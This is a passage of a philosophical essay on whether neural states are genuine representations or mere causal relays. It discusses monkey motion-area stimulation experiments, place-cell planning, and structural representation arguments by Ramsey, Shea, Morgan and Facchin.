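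Krakauer and Ramsey can avoid the problem by claiming only that the causal facts neuroscientists usually establish wouldn't make a state a representation, but they then have to say which facts would.

### How a later process uses the state

Sprevak and Fallon say that Krakauer and Ramsey think the evidence should depend, for example, on how higher-level computational operations "consume" the state. Neuroscientists would therefore have to study those operations as well as the state. The two imaginary experiments below illustrate what this might involve.

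In the first, researchers look for reuse across tasks. A person who has been eating the ripe apples is now asked to throw them away and eat the unripe ones. If stimulating the same neurons made the person eat an apple in the first task and throw it away in the second, the effect of the neurons' activity on behaviour would depend on what the person was supposed to do with ripe apples. A relay with a fixed connection to eating could not produce this result.

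In the second, researchers show someone an apple, take it away, and a minute later show another and ask which is riper. The state that the first apple produced has to last until the second appears, and a later process has to compare the two. A state can last without having content. A lift button stays lit after someone presses it, and a simple latch explains why. The comparison is better evidence of content, because it suggests that the state stands in for an apple that is no longer there.

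A 2015 experiment that Pohl and colleagues describe may come close to meeting the standard. De Lavilléon and colleagues recorded place cells in sleeping animals and used the cells' activity to trigger stimulation of a reward pathway in the brain. After waking, the animals showed goal-directed behaviour towards the place where those cells normally fire. If they had only lingered there after arriving by chance, we could say that the cells' firing had become rewarding. But to head for a place from somewhere else, an animal needs some process that connects the cells' activity to a location it isn't in. Recording an awake animal would give us a relay account, in which being at the place causes the cells to fire and the firing affects what the animal does there. That account would not have predicted the animals' behaviour after waking.

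It is harder to say what distinguishes consumption from more complicated relaying. A switch that reversed the connection between the neurons and the person's arm would produce the right result when the instructions changed. Similarly, a staircase light with a switch at each end can be wired to come on only when both switches are up or both are down. The circuit combines two earlier states according to a rule, and we could connect its output to another circuit that combines it with something else. This is a computation in a fairly ordinary sense, but few people would say that the current in the wire represents the fact that the switches match.

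If consumption means only that a later computation takes the state as an input, the standard is too weak. If it means that the consumer treats the state as being about ripeness, we need to know what "treating" amounts to, and Ramsey complained that one reading of Millikan doesn't tell us. The most defensible version seems to be a matter of degree. The more processes use a state, and the more their different uses make sense given one fact about the world, the stronger the case that it represents that fact. This version doesn't give a sharp boundary, but Ramsey admitted that his original challenge also required a judgement call.

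One can hold neurons to a stricter standard and still believe in mental representations. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* accepts cognitive representations at "higher levels of analysis" and doubts only that neural states have been shown to serve as representations. Earlier, in *Two views on the cognitive brain*, Barack and Krakauer defined cognition as computation over meaningful representations in the brain and argued that various kinds of neural organisation, especially populations of neurons, can realise these representations.

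If a person represents an apple as ripe, the vehicle of that representation is presumably in the brain, even if it is a pattern across millions of cells. Anyone who accepts the mental representation but denies that there is a neural one would therefore have to explain what else the vehicle could be. The claim that no single cell is the vehicle is easier to accept. But a whole population of cells could also be a relay, just as a cable can contain many wires, so researchers would still need to study how later processes use its activity.

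### Predicting new cases

The best reply on behalf of content is that it helps us predict cases nobody has tested yet. A list of causal links might record that certain red apples produced a high response and that the person then ate them, but we couldn't use it to predict the response to a pear. If the response represents ripeness, we can predict that it will also be high for a ripe pear, at least if the person can tell when pears are ripe.

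However, a causal explanation doesn't have to be a list. "The response depends on ripeness" makes the same prediction about the pear. One suggestion is that content justifies singling out a distant cause, such as ripeness. In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Chirimuuta illustrates this with the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. The proximate cause of a bird's migration might be a change in day length, for example, while the ultimate cause is that ancestors who migrated left more offspring. The comparison supports the idea that scientists sometimes have good reason to mention a distant cause and leave out the steps in between. But Mayr's ultimate causes are still causes, and we can cite them without supposing that anything in the bird represents its ancestors.

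A detailed causal description can predict responses to new stimuli better than the content it replaces. Researchers call certain cells in the macaque brain face cells, but Pohl and colleagues report that in 2023 Vinken and colleagues could explain these cells' preference for faces by their responses to more general visual features. Artificial networks trained to recognise objects detect the same features. If we want to predict how strongly one of these cells will respond to a new picture of something other than a face, knowing which of these features the picture contains helps more than knowing that it doesn't show a face.

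We also don't need content to explain why one inner state is connected to so many things. Someone might judge an apple ripe by its colour, smell or feel, and might then eat, store or sell it. Linking each way of judging directly to each action takes nine connections, but linking them all through a single state takes only six. This is a good reason to posit the state, whether or not it has content.

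Content is more useful for predicting new uses. Suppose the person has only ever chosen apples to eat themselves, and now starts choosing them for a horse that likes them ripe. We can't predict which apples the horse will get just from knowing that the response depends on ripeness and causes eating. But if the response represents ripeness, and the person wants to please the horse, we can predict that they will use the same response to choose its apples. Advocates of causal mediators could add that the response is available to any process that needs information about ripeness. But they would then be describing the kind of consumption that Krakauer and Ramsey apparently want to see, and Ramsey might well agree that the response is a representation.

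The reply about new cases is therefore strongest for the states that meet the stricter standard. It doesn't help with the frog's fly detector, because philosophers usually describe its firing as having only one use. It also doesn't refute Egan, who can say that "represents ripeness" is a convenient summary of the state's causes and many possible effects. But if researchers can use that summary to predict effects they haven't yet observed, it has a use beyond making the theory easier to understand.

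Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the connection between inner states and new cases more precise. Their main example is a task in which a child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the relation between the shapes (same or different) is also the relation between the faces. A simple algorithm checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the faces match, and then checks whether the two answers agree. A system runs this algorithm only if interfering with the system has the same results as interfering with the algorithm, once we translate between them:

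τ(Run(*L* with *i*)) = Run(*H* with ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the system, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is a change to the system, ω(*i*) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the system's states into the algorithm's. In earlier experiments, Geiger and other colleagues had found this algorithm in an artificial neural network that could do the task. None of the checks corresponded to a particular group of neurons, and the researchers found the structure only when they rotated the mathematical space that describes the neurons' activity.

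But if any translation is allowed, the requirement becomes too easy to meet. Imagine a second system that checks whether the shapes match but works out the final answer directly from all four items, without a separate check on the faces. We could still find a "face check" in it by comparing the shape check with the final answer, since the two agree exactly when the faces match. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly minimal conditions, a suitable translation makes any network that solves a task count as running any algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues therefore think that for many purposes we should prefer translations that help us predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child really has a separate check for whether two things match, and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Geiger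 and colleagues cite evidence that finding such inner variables in language models helps to predict how the models will perform on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one that gives prices in Turkish lira.

This prediction seems to need structure rather than content. It needs some part of the child's brain to go into one state when two things match and another when they don't, and the final check to depend on that state. Geiger and colleagues say this part represents sameness because it carries information about whether the faces match, the system uses that information, and the part can be wrong. But they assume that the system's inputs and outputs already have content, and on their account the part in between gets its content from its position. The staircase light has a similar structure, and we hesitate to say its wiring represents anything partly because we don't think the switches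 do. Without the assumption about inputs and outputs, we would have no reason to call the child's inner state a representation of sameness, but we could still make the same prediction about the arrows.

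## Are neural representations observed or inferred?

Krakauer and Ramsey treat a neural representation as a posit, which we should accept only if it explains something that a causal mediator wouldn't. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, had already rejected this framing, arguing that experimenters routinely observe and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory. If so, representations are as real as neurons, and we no longer believe in them just because they figure in a successful theory.

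Thomson and Piccinini compare the debate over representations to a nineteenth-century dispute about whether nerve fibres formed one continuous network or belonged to separate cells. Better stains, and eventually the electron microscope, settled that dispute in favour of separate cells, and nobody had to take a side to trust a microscope. Thomson and Piccinini think representations have likewise gone from being posited to being observed. The neurologist John Hughlings Jackson posited what we now call motor representations in the 1860s, and researchers have since found many ways to record and alter them.

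On their definition, a sensory state represents that something is so if the system producing it has the function of producing states that carry this information and can guide behaviour accordingly. They think experimenters can establish that a signal is a sensory representation by showing three things:

- The signal carries information about something outside the system.
- A range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar external states.
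- The system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

To count as motor representations, signals have to correlate systematically with future states of the body or its surroundings and cause the movements that bring those states about. A command to pick up an orange fails if the hand misses it.

### Moving dots in area MT

One of Thomson and Piccinini's main examples is area MT, where Salzman, Britten and Newsome biased monkeys' reports of motion by stimulating neurons. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes that experiment and two others that used the same task.

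A monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while dots moved in a circular patch elsewhere on the screen. Some of the dots moved together in one direction, and the rest moved at random. After a second or two the dots disappeared and two lights came on, one for each possible direction. The monkey looked at one of the lights to report which way the dots had moved, and it got a drink if it was correct. The experimenters kept the percentage of dots moving together low enough that the monkeys often made mistakes.

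More than 90% of the neurons in MT respond selectively to the direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons tend to prefer the same direction. A weak current from a fine electrode therefore excites mainly neurons with the same preference. At each site, the experimenters found the neurons' preferred direction and the part of the visual field they responded to. They showed the dots there, moving in either the preferred or the opposite direction. On a random half of the trials, they switched the current on for as long as the dots were visible.

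The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of the 62 sites, which came from three monkeys. At 29 of those 30, it made them report the preferred direction more often. Newsome and colleagues measured the size of the effect in dots. Let *c* be the percentage of dots moving together, with a plus sign for the preferred direction and a minus sign for the opposite one, and let P(*c*) be the chance that the monkey reports the preferred direction. When the current was on, the chance became roughly

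P(*c* + *k*)

where *k* is the percentage of extra dots that would have had the same effect as the current. In one experiment *k* was 7.7, and in another it was 20.1. Suppose the neurons prefer upward motion and 5% of the dots are moving down. With *k* at 7.7, the monkey will choose as if 2.7% of them were moving up. This is a large effect, since in one recording session a monkey needed only 6.1% of the dots to move together to be right 82% of the time.

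The current is unlikely to have simply made the monkeys move their eyes in a certain direction, because the positions of the lights varied widely between sites and had no consistent relation to the direction of motion. At two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the neurons preferred opposite directions, the current biased the monkey in opposite ways. It had little or no effect when the dots were outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons responded to. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) later found that stimulation also sped up decisions in favour of the preferred direction and slowed down decisions in favour of the opposite one.

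In another of the 1990 experiments, destroying a small part of MT in one half of the brain raised the percentage of dots a monkey needed to tell the directions apart by a factor of three to eight. The effect was limited to the side of the visual field that the damaged area served, and the monkey could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. The remaining experiment compared single neurons with the monkeys and found that, for 76% of the neurons, the percentage of dots needed to tell the directions apart using the neuron's firing was within a factor of two of the percentage the monkey needed.

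Newsome and colleagues conclude that the monkeys' judgements in this task depended partly on direction-selective neurons in MT. They don't extend this conclusion to all motion perception, because they had chosen a display that suited these neurons. The monkeys also recovered fully from partial damage to MT.

### What the monkeys' choices show

Thomson and Piccinini argue that MT meets all three criteria. Its neurons carry information about motion, their preferences vary systematically across the area, and the effects of the current and the damage show that the brain uses their activity.

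A relay could still have produced the main result, for the reasons in Krakauer and Ramsey's argument. The control with the dots in a different place is harder to explain by a relay with a fixed connection to the eyes. The current affected the monkey's answer only when the neurons responded to the part of the scene the monkey was judging, so how the brain used their activity seems to have depended on the task. This isn't decisive, because when the dots were elsewhere, the stimulated neurons also lacked their usual visual input, which may be why the current had less effect.

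The experiment provides less evidence about content, because the monkey had only two answers to choose from. If it reports "up" more often, the stimulated activity might mean that the dots are moving up, that they are moving up at a certain speed, or just that there is more upward than downward motion. Thomson and Piccinini themselves say that MT represents depth as well as motion. Experiments with more possible answers could rule out some of these interpretations.

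The three criteria don't entitle us to say that the monkey's neurons misrepresented the motion when the dots moved down and the current made it report "up". On Thomson and Piccinini's definition, a state can misrepresent because the system has the function of producing states that carry certain information, but their criteria don't require experimenters to show that the system has this function. The electrodes recorded the neurons' activity, and we need a further argument to establish their function.

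### If you can spray them

Bence Nanay also appeals to experiments, in *Entity realism about mental representations* (2022). Drayson writes in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (2025) that Nanay, like Thomson and Piccinini, draws on Ian Hacking, who argued in 1983 that we can have good reason to believe in a thing without believing any particular theory about it. Hacking's example was an experiment in which physicists changed the electric charge on a very cold niobium ball by spraying it with electrons. He said of such particles that "if you can spray them, they are real", because we use them as tools to affect something else.

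Nanay applies this to motor representations, which help determine where we reach and how wide we open our hands. In the experiments he cites, researchers changed the location or size of an object and measured the effect on people's reach or grip. Nanay concludes that the researchers were manipulating motor representations, and that we can be realists about these representations without deciding whether representational theories of the mind are correct.

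Drayson replies that the researchers manipulated only the object. They inferred that the change had passed through a motor representation because this seemed the best explanation of what the hand did. That may be a good inference, but it is the usual way of supporting a theoretical posit, and Nanay wanted an alternative.

The MT experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters stimulated the neurons directly. Drayson accepts that such an experiment may give us a reason, independent of any theory of representation, to believe in certain neural properties. But to know that the experimenters were manipulating a *representation*, we would have to know that the neurons' firing represents a direction, which requires a theory of content.

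Drayson makes a similar point about observation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer neural activity, so Drayson doesn't think it lets us observe even the activity. An electrode beside a single neuron comes closer to observing it, but someone still has to decide whether the activity meets a theory's criteria for a representation. If we used "observe" loosely enough to include conclusions that we reach with a theory's help, neural representations would be observable, but so would other well-supported posits.

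Drayson seems right about this, but the point weakens Thomson and Piccinini's argument less than one might expect. A biologist needs to know what a pump is to see that the heart is one, but once people agree on what a pump has to do, they can settle the question by examining the heart. Similarly, if Thomson and Piccinini have chosen the right criteria, the experiments leave little doubt that MT contains representations of motion.

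Ramsey objects to criteria of this kind, so more recordings of the same sort wouldn't change his mind. For example, the temperature sensor in a thermostat meets all three. Thomson and Piccinini could exclude the sensor because their definition covers only the states of agents. But this reply has the same weakness as Akagi's appeal to organisms, because a state in an agent could do the same job as the sensor.

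### Do the recordings contain anything like a map?

Ramsey accepts that structural representations are genuine, so finding one in the brain would answer him better. Piccinini later wrote, in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, that neural representations are structural. Facchin explains the view's appeal in *Neural Representations Unobserved*. A map's shape helps determine what it represents and also affects where its user goes. If the brain contained something similar, its content would be part of the mechanism that produces behaviour. Facchin argues that nobody has observed such a structure in the brain.

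Facchin mainly requires that the parts of a single vehicle correspond one-to-one with parts of what it represents, and that one relation between those parts correspond to one relation in the world. On an ordinary map, for example, being further left corresponds to being further west. The similarity must also guide action, so that someone with a worse map is more likely to get lost.

Individual neurons don't seem to meet this requirement, because there is no obvious way to divide a neuron's response into parts that stand for parts of a stimulus. As Facchin points out, neuroscientists would find it bizarre to say that the first spike in a burst represents the leftmost part of a bar.

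Groups of neurons look more promising, because many are laid out like maps. In the visual area MT, for example, neurons that respond most to similar directions of motion are close together. But Facchin argues that this layout doesn't guide action, because the animal would behave the same if its neurons were moved around but kept all their connections and responses.

Facchin's evidence includes a 2016 study in which Hartmann and colleagues gave rats infrared sensors and connected them to the brain area that responds to touch. In some rats the connections followed the layout of the body map in that area. Rats whose connections didn't follow it learned more slowly but eventually did just as well. Thomson and Piccinini cite the same study to show that spatial mappings matter, because rats became disoriented when the experimenters scrambled the connections after the rats had learned to use them.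 These findings are compatible, and they suggest that a rat needs a stable correspondence that the rest of its brain has learned to use, but that the correspondence needn't resemble the layout of anything. This fits the criterion of systematic mapping but doesn't support the idea that these maps work by resemblance.

Facchin also objects that neurons rarely correspond to just one thing. Neurons in MT respond to a stimulus's location, size, speed and depth as well as its direction. This objection seems too strict, because a population can carry precise information about direction even if each neuron responds to several features. One could also look for a similarity between the whole range of a population's responses and the whole range of stimuli, with similar directions producing similar responses. Facchin replies that this range of responses is an abstraction and can't be a vehicle, because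 a neuron can't have two firing rates at once, so the responses never exist together.

Facchin's argument is mainly a problem for Piccinini's later view, since the 2018 paper depends less on structural representations. But it still leaves Thomson and Piccinini with an awkward choice. Experimenters have clearly observed states that meet the three criteria, but Ramsey can call them relays. He would find it harder to dismiss structural representations, but nobody has observed any if Facchin is right.

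### Inferring representations from behaviour

Aizawa accepts that scientists infer representations. He calls the inference *abduction*, which means inferring a hypothesis because it explains some evidence. Abduction differs from inference to the best explanation, which is also supposed to provide a way of choosing between rival explanations.

Aizawa's example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on the nerve impulse. Thomson and Piccinini mention them too, for recording the impulse's precise shape in 1939. But in the work that won them a Nobel Prize, Hodgkin and Huxley also explained the impulse. They measured electric currents across the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre and proposed that sodium flows in and potassium then flows out, decades before anyone could record from one of the channels that let the ions through. Aizawa argues that if abduction was respectable there, we shouldn't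 reject it out of hand when psychologists use it to posit representations.

He adds that scientists combine inferences from behaviour with recordings from single cells. For example, Tolman inferred his rats' cognitive maps from their behaviour, and other researchers later recorded from place cells. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Aizawa thinks Pohl and colleagues overlook this source of evidence, which doesn't need to start from a correlation between a cell and a stimulus.

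Thomson and Piccinini describe research on memory that illustrates this coordination. A monkey sees a red square, the screen goes blank for ten seconds, and the monkey must then pick the red square rather than a blue circle. Its success suggests that some inner state preserved information about the square. In a related task, a monkey must remember where a cue appeared and later look there. Recordings show that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing during the delay, and which ones fire depends on where the cue was. The firing might concern the cue or the eye movement the monkey is about to make, so researchers have designed other tasks to separate the two. As Drayson notes, Thomson and Piccinini say that behaviour "lets us infer" that this kind of memory is representational, so they are closer to Aizawa than their paper's title suggests.

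Abduction gives us a good reason to believe in the vehicle, here a state that lasts through the delay and differs from one cue to another. It is less clear that it gives us a reason to believe that this state has content. Positing only a long-lasting causal mediator would also explain the monkey's success, and abduction as Aizawa defines it gives us no way to choose between the two explanations. He admits that he can't yet say what "coordinating" the two kinds of evidence involves.

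Hodgkin and Huxley's explanation was convincing partly because their equations predicted the shape and speed of the impulse. An equally strong case for content would require a prediction that researchers could derive from a neural state's content but not from its causes and effects alone.

### Latent structures

Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan think participants in the debate have gone wrong by assuming that single neurons encode information in their spikes and that this is fundamental to neural representation. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary of the proposal, saying that an animal has neural representations means that *latent structures* govern how the whole animal responds. These structures might take many physical forms, and for some of them it would hardly matter what makes an individual neuron fire.

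Burnston's *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* describes in more detail how a vehicle could be spread across a population. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to several features of a task at once, so researchers can't divide them neatly into groups with one content each. Instead, they might record from 100 neurons and treat the activity at each moment as a point in a 100-dimensional space. *Principal components analysis* then finds the few directions along which the points vary most. As the animal performs the task, the point traces a path, and Burnston takes the vehicles to be paths that differ with the important features of the task.

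This weakens Facchin's objection that neurons respond to too many things, since no single neuron has to stand for anything. The notes of a tune are parts of it even though they don't exist at the same time, so Facchin couldn't deny that the stages of a path are parts of one vehicle just because they occur at different times. A better reason for caution is that the stimulation in MT worked by exciting a small cluster of neurons with a shared preference, so at least some vehicles may be fairly local.

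Treating populations rather than single neurons as the vehicles of representation doesn't settle whether they have content, since a whole population can also be a relay. Burnston thinks his account supports at least a limited realism about neural representation, but he acknowledges the worry that content adds nothing to the causal explanation.

### Being useful and being there

Eric Hochstein's paper in the same special issue helps to explain why neither experiments nor abduction has settled the matter. As Sprevak and Fallon report, Hochstein distinguishes two ways of fitting mental representation into a scientific view of the world. We can show that it is a useful posit in science, or that it is made of natural ingredients. Hochstein argues that we can't pursue either without the other.

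Thomson and Piccinini need to say what would count as a representation before they can show that representations exist. The best reason to prefer one set of criteria to another is probably that the states meeting it help to explain something *as* representations, which brings back the question of whether representations are useful in explanations. Aizawa starts with useful explanations, but it is hard to tell whether an explanation in terms of an inner map is literally true without some idea of what in the brain would make it true.

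At least in MT, the vehicles do well on both counts, because the neurons exist and their activity helps to explain which way the monkeys say the dots are moving. Describing the activity as being about upward motion is also useful, but these experiments don't identify a further natural fact that gives it this content. If Hochstein is right, that is a difficulty for anyone who thinks usefulness alone can justify positing content in science. Egan can reply that content is useful only as a gloss, and that the vehicles are the only posits that need to be shown to exist.

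## Do maps and models in the brain need content to work?

A map seems a better candidate than MT for a vehicle whose content matters to how it works. The map's layout guides a hiker and also helps to make it a map of the terrain. This is why Ramsey accepts that structural representations meet the job description challenge.

Morgan (2013) spells out the reasoning in *Representations gone mental*. A brain that contained a model of its surroundings could use the model to deal with them successfully, but only because the model shares their structure. Nobody inside the head would have to read the model, since a computation can work on its form alone. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had suggested in 1943 that an animal with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could try out actions before performing them.

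### Four places and four cells

A *structural correspondence* is a mapping from one set of things to another that preserves a relation. In the definition that Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are vehicles, and f matches each vehicle with something in the world. Under the formula, relation V holds between two vehicles exactly when relation H holds between the things f matches them with.

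Suppose a rat has one brain cell for each of four places: its home, a pond, a tree and some food. Activity takes 10 milliseconds to pass between two cells for every metre of path between their places.

| Path | Length | Cells | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to pond | 2 m | A to B | 20 ms |
| Pond to food | 5 m | B to D | 50 ms |
| Home to tree | 3 m | A to C | 30 ms |
| Tree to food | 2 m | C to D | 20 ms |

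The rat can reach the food by a 7-metre route past the pond or a 5-metre route past the tree. If cell A fires while the rat sits at home, activity reaches cell D after 70 milliseconds through B and after 50 milliseconds through C. A rat that follows whichever sequence finishes first will take the shorter route.

Correspondences like this are easy to find because the definition allows V to be any relation. If we matched four coins with the four places and called two coins "linked" whenever a path joins their places, the coins would correspond to the places too. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London corresponded, under some mapping, to India's towns and rivers before the Survey of India charted the country. The rat's cells also correspond to many things besides the rat's surroundings, such as four towns whose distances from one another are in the same proportions.

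Ramsey answers that what we want to explain determines what the brain is modelling. If we want to know how a rat finds its way home, its inner map is a map of its surroundings and not of some stars in Andromeda. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists studied the rats. Egan could accept something close to this, but it is awkward for a realist like Ramsey. Morgan also finds hints of a better answer in Ramsey's book, namely that causal connections between the map, the surroundings and the rat's behaviour narrow down what the map represents.

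### Making use of a correspondence

Shea develops an answer of this kind, on which a correspondence can give a state content only if the system could use it. For the system to be able to use it, later processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, so that the same relation has the same sort of effect whichever vehicles stand in it. The relation in the world must also matter to something the system has the function of doing, such as reaching food. If the correspondence then helps to explain how the system does this, the system is *exploiting* it, and the relation between the vehicles represents the relation in the world.

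The coins fail because no process responds to whether they are "linked". Vervet monkeys, a less artificial case, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so we could define a relation among the calls that mirrors height. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds to it without comparing it with the others.

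A honeybee's dance indicates the direction of nectar, and the differences between dances mirror the differences between directions. Shea nevertheless denies that bees exploit this correspondence, because a bee deciding where to fly doesn't use the relation between one dance and another.

Shea's condition also clarifies Ramsey's example of the car with a groove. The philosopher Robert Cummins described a similar car in 1996, steered by a pin in a slotted card. Nothing detects where Cummins's car is after it sets off. Its wheels move the pin by the right amount as they turn, which works only because distances along the card match distances along the track. If a sensor continually detected the car's location and set the pin accordingly, the car could take the same bends without exploiting that match.

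### Place cells and planned routes

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells in freely moving rats in 1971 and proposed that the hippocampus works as a spatial map. But as Shea explains, place cells could exist without forming a map. A rat could learn to pull a lever in one corner of a box by associating the place cell for that corner with pulling the lever, without using any relation between place cells. The physical arrangement of the cells isn't a map either, since neighbouring cells in the hippocampus don't stand for neighbouring places.

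Shea thinks the rat uses the relation of *co-activation*. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, probably because the rat has often walked from one place to the other. When a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken before (*replay*). They also fire in sequences that match a route the rat is about to take (*preplay*). In a 2013 study by Pfeiffer and Foster, such sequences led to places where the rats had found rewards. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found in 2015 that they could also lead to a place where a rat had only seen someone put food.

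Shea takes this as evidence that rats use the sequences to plan, and supposes that a rat chooses a short route by choosing a short sequence. In most models the search is less orderly than in the example with four cells, because activity starts from the cell for the rewarded place and spreads outwards along many routes at once. In either case, co-activation stands in for distance. Shea concludes that the co-activation of two place cells represents that their places are close together.

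The evidence for the supposition is incomplete. A sequence that occurs just before a journey may help the rat choose its route, or it may reflect a choice that another part of the brain has already made. To find out which, researchers would need to alter the sequences and see whether the rat then chose a different route. The experiment that rewarded sleeping animals when certain place cells fired shows that these cells can affect where an animal goes, but not that the animal compares the lengths of routes.

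If rats do plan in this way, place cells are more than a set of receptors. Shea imagines adding a cell that doesn't respond to any place but activates certain other place cells and is active after them. This cell would represent a place purely because of its relations to the others. In the example with four cells, a fifth cell that was 10 milliseconds from A and 20 milliseconds from C could stand for a spot on the path to the tree, even if being at that spot had never made the cell fire. The receptor notion can't explain this, because it requires the place to regularly cause the cell to fire.

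People may have similar models of things that are not spatial. Huys and colleagues taught people to move between six boxes by pressing a left or right button, with each move winning or losing money. They never saw a diagram of the connections, but their choices suggested that they thought through sequences of moves in advance. They also tended to ignore any sequence that began with a large loss. In one case this meant missing the best sequence of three moves, which lost 70 pence at first but gained 50 pence overall. Shea suggests that the order in which one brain state leads to another stands in for the order of the boxes, but he offers this only as a possibility, since nobody knows the neural details.

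### Thermometers and plants

Artiga (2026) explains that defenders of representation turned to structural representations partly to answer the charge that their theories counted too many things as representations. Mere detectors were not supposed to qualify as structural representations, but Morgan argues that they do.

Morgan makes Ramsey's notion precise by borrowing an account from the psychologist Randy Gallistel. A system represents another if it has a matching structure, if causal connections between the two maintain the match, and if the match helps to guide behaviour towards the other system. The metal strip in a thermostat meets these conditions. It bends further as the room gets warmer, so the relations among its states match the relations among temperatures, and its state controls the heating. Even a car's oil light has a simple matching structure, with one state for enough oil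 and another for too little. Morgan concludes that receptors and structural representations are the same thing.

One could reply that a real map also works when its user is away from the place it shows. Morgan responds with the example of a plant, *Lavatera cretica*, which turns its leaves overnight to face where the sun will rise. It can keep doing so for several days without sunlight because it has an internal clock whose structure matches the cycle of day and night. In correspondence with Morgan, Ramsey has agreed that such clocks might be structural representations.

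Morgan concludes from this that having a structural representation isn't what makes something mental, so we need a richer notion to explain memory and imagination. Morgan doesn't conclude that the brain contains no representations. The argument makes it harder to see what content explains, though it doesn't refute Ramsey's claim that maps are representations, since he never said that only minds could have them. We can explain the leaves' movement by saying that the clock takes about 24 hours to complete a cycle, as the Earth does, and that facing the sunrise brings the plant more light. Adding that the clock *represents* the time of day doesn't seem to improve the explanation.

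### A smoke alarm with a memory

Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, draws a harsher lesson from the same similarity. If receptors are only relays, and some receptors have everything that makes a state a structural representation, then structural representations fail Ramsey's challenge too. Facchin's target is a demanding account by the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, which has four conditions:

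- The state has a structure similar to that of its target.
- The system exploits this similarity to guide its actions towards the target.
- The system can use the state without being in causal contact with the target.
- The system can detect the state's errors.

Facchin imagines a smoke alarm on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce heavy, poisonous fumes. The fumes stay near the floor, where the alarm can't detect them, and remain after the fire has gone out. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the alarm rings and keeps it ringing for a while after the smoke clears. A longer fire produces more fumes and also leaves more charge in the capacitor, so the charge matches the amount of fumes even though the fumes never affect it. The engineer then adds a timer that turns the alarm off unless a heat sensor confirms that there was a fire, which lets the system correct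 false alarms.

According to Facchin, the capacitor now meets all four conditions, but it works just as a battery would. Calling its charge a representation of fumes adds nothing to the explanation of how the alarm works.

The argument is weakest on whether the alarm exploits a similarity of structure. Facchin argues that every system with a receptor does, because the receptor's states must occur in the same order as the states they indicate. If a room warms steadily but the thermostat's strip goes through its states in the wrong order, the heating will come on at the wrong time.

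The order matters only because the strip has to be in the right state at each moment. Nothing in the thermostat responds to the relation between one state and another. The rat in the four-cell example chooses its route by comparing two sums of delays, so no single delay determines its choice. Shea's condition seems to capture this difference. Facchin objects that we have no good reason to exclude relations in time, since many structural representations in neuroscience are patterns that unfold over time. But the difference doesn't depend on excluding them, because the rat's sequences also unfold over time.

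A simple machine could still pass the stricter test. Suppose a robot sends signals down wires whose lengths match those of a building's corridors, and takes the corridor whose signal arrives first. We would naturally call the wires a map of the corridors, even though the robot has no mind. This supports Morgan's claim that structural representations needn't be mental, but counts against Facchin's claim that they are no more than relays.

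### Two kinds of objection

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend structural representations by separating two kinds of objection. The *conceptual* objection is that meeting the four conditions wouldn't make something a representation. The *empirical* objection is that, even if it might, the best explanations of the brain don't include anything of the kind. Facchin's objection about the alarm is conceptual, so no recording from a rat could answer it. Philosophical argument can't remove the empirical doubt about whether rats use preplay to choose a route.

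Max Bennett and Peter Hacker raise another conceptual objection. They think that only a whole animal can represent anything, and that it makes no sense to say part of its brain does. Lee and Calder reply that science sometimes finds the same property in a whole and in its parts. Planets rotate, for example, and so do the atoms in them. This shows that the idea is not absurd, but we still need a reason to think representation is like rotation.

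Their main empirical example is an approach that treats the brain, the body and the surroundings as a single system and uses equations to describe how it changes. Its supporters often compare thinking to the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms swing outwards and gradually close a valve. The equations predict everything the governor does, whether or not we say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed.

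In 2009, Stephen and colleagues applied the approach to problem-solving. People had to work out which way one gear in a series would turn, and with practice they discovered they could just count the gears. The researchers predicted this change of strategy from the way people moved. Lee and Calder argue that such equations needn't conflict with inner models, because they may describe how groups of neurons make up a model. That seems right. Predicting when people will start counting also doesn't settle what happens in the brain when they count.

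Lee and Calder offer three ways to answer Facchin. Defenders could look for a fifth condition that receptors don't meet, but no good candidate is available. They could accept that a few elaborate receptors are representations. That would not make representations turn up everywhere, but defenders would have to count the capacitor as one. Or they could say that being a representation is a matter of degree, and that the structure a rat uses to plan a route is much richer than anything in a thermostat.

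Richness alone probably doesn't make something a representation. Morgan points out that a fuel gauge distinguishes more states than an oil light, but that this only makes it a more discriminating instrument. Lee and Calder argue more convincingly that defenders should specify what kind of correspondence is used in planning a route, and Shea's account specifies much of it.

### Damaging the map

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue in *Structural representations* that structural similarity is causally relevant to success. They count one thing as causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second. So if making an inner map less like the terrain makes an animal worse at finding its way, the similarity is what they call the "fuel of success".

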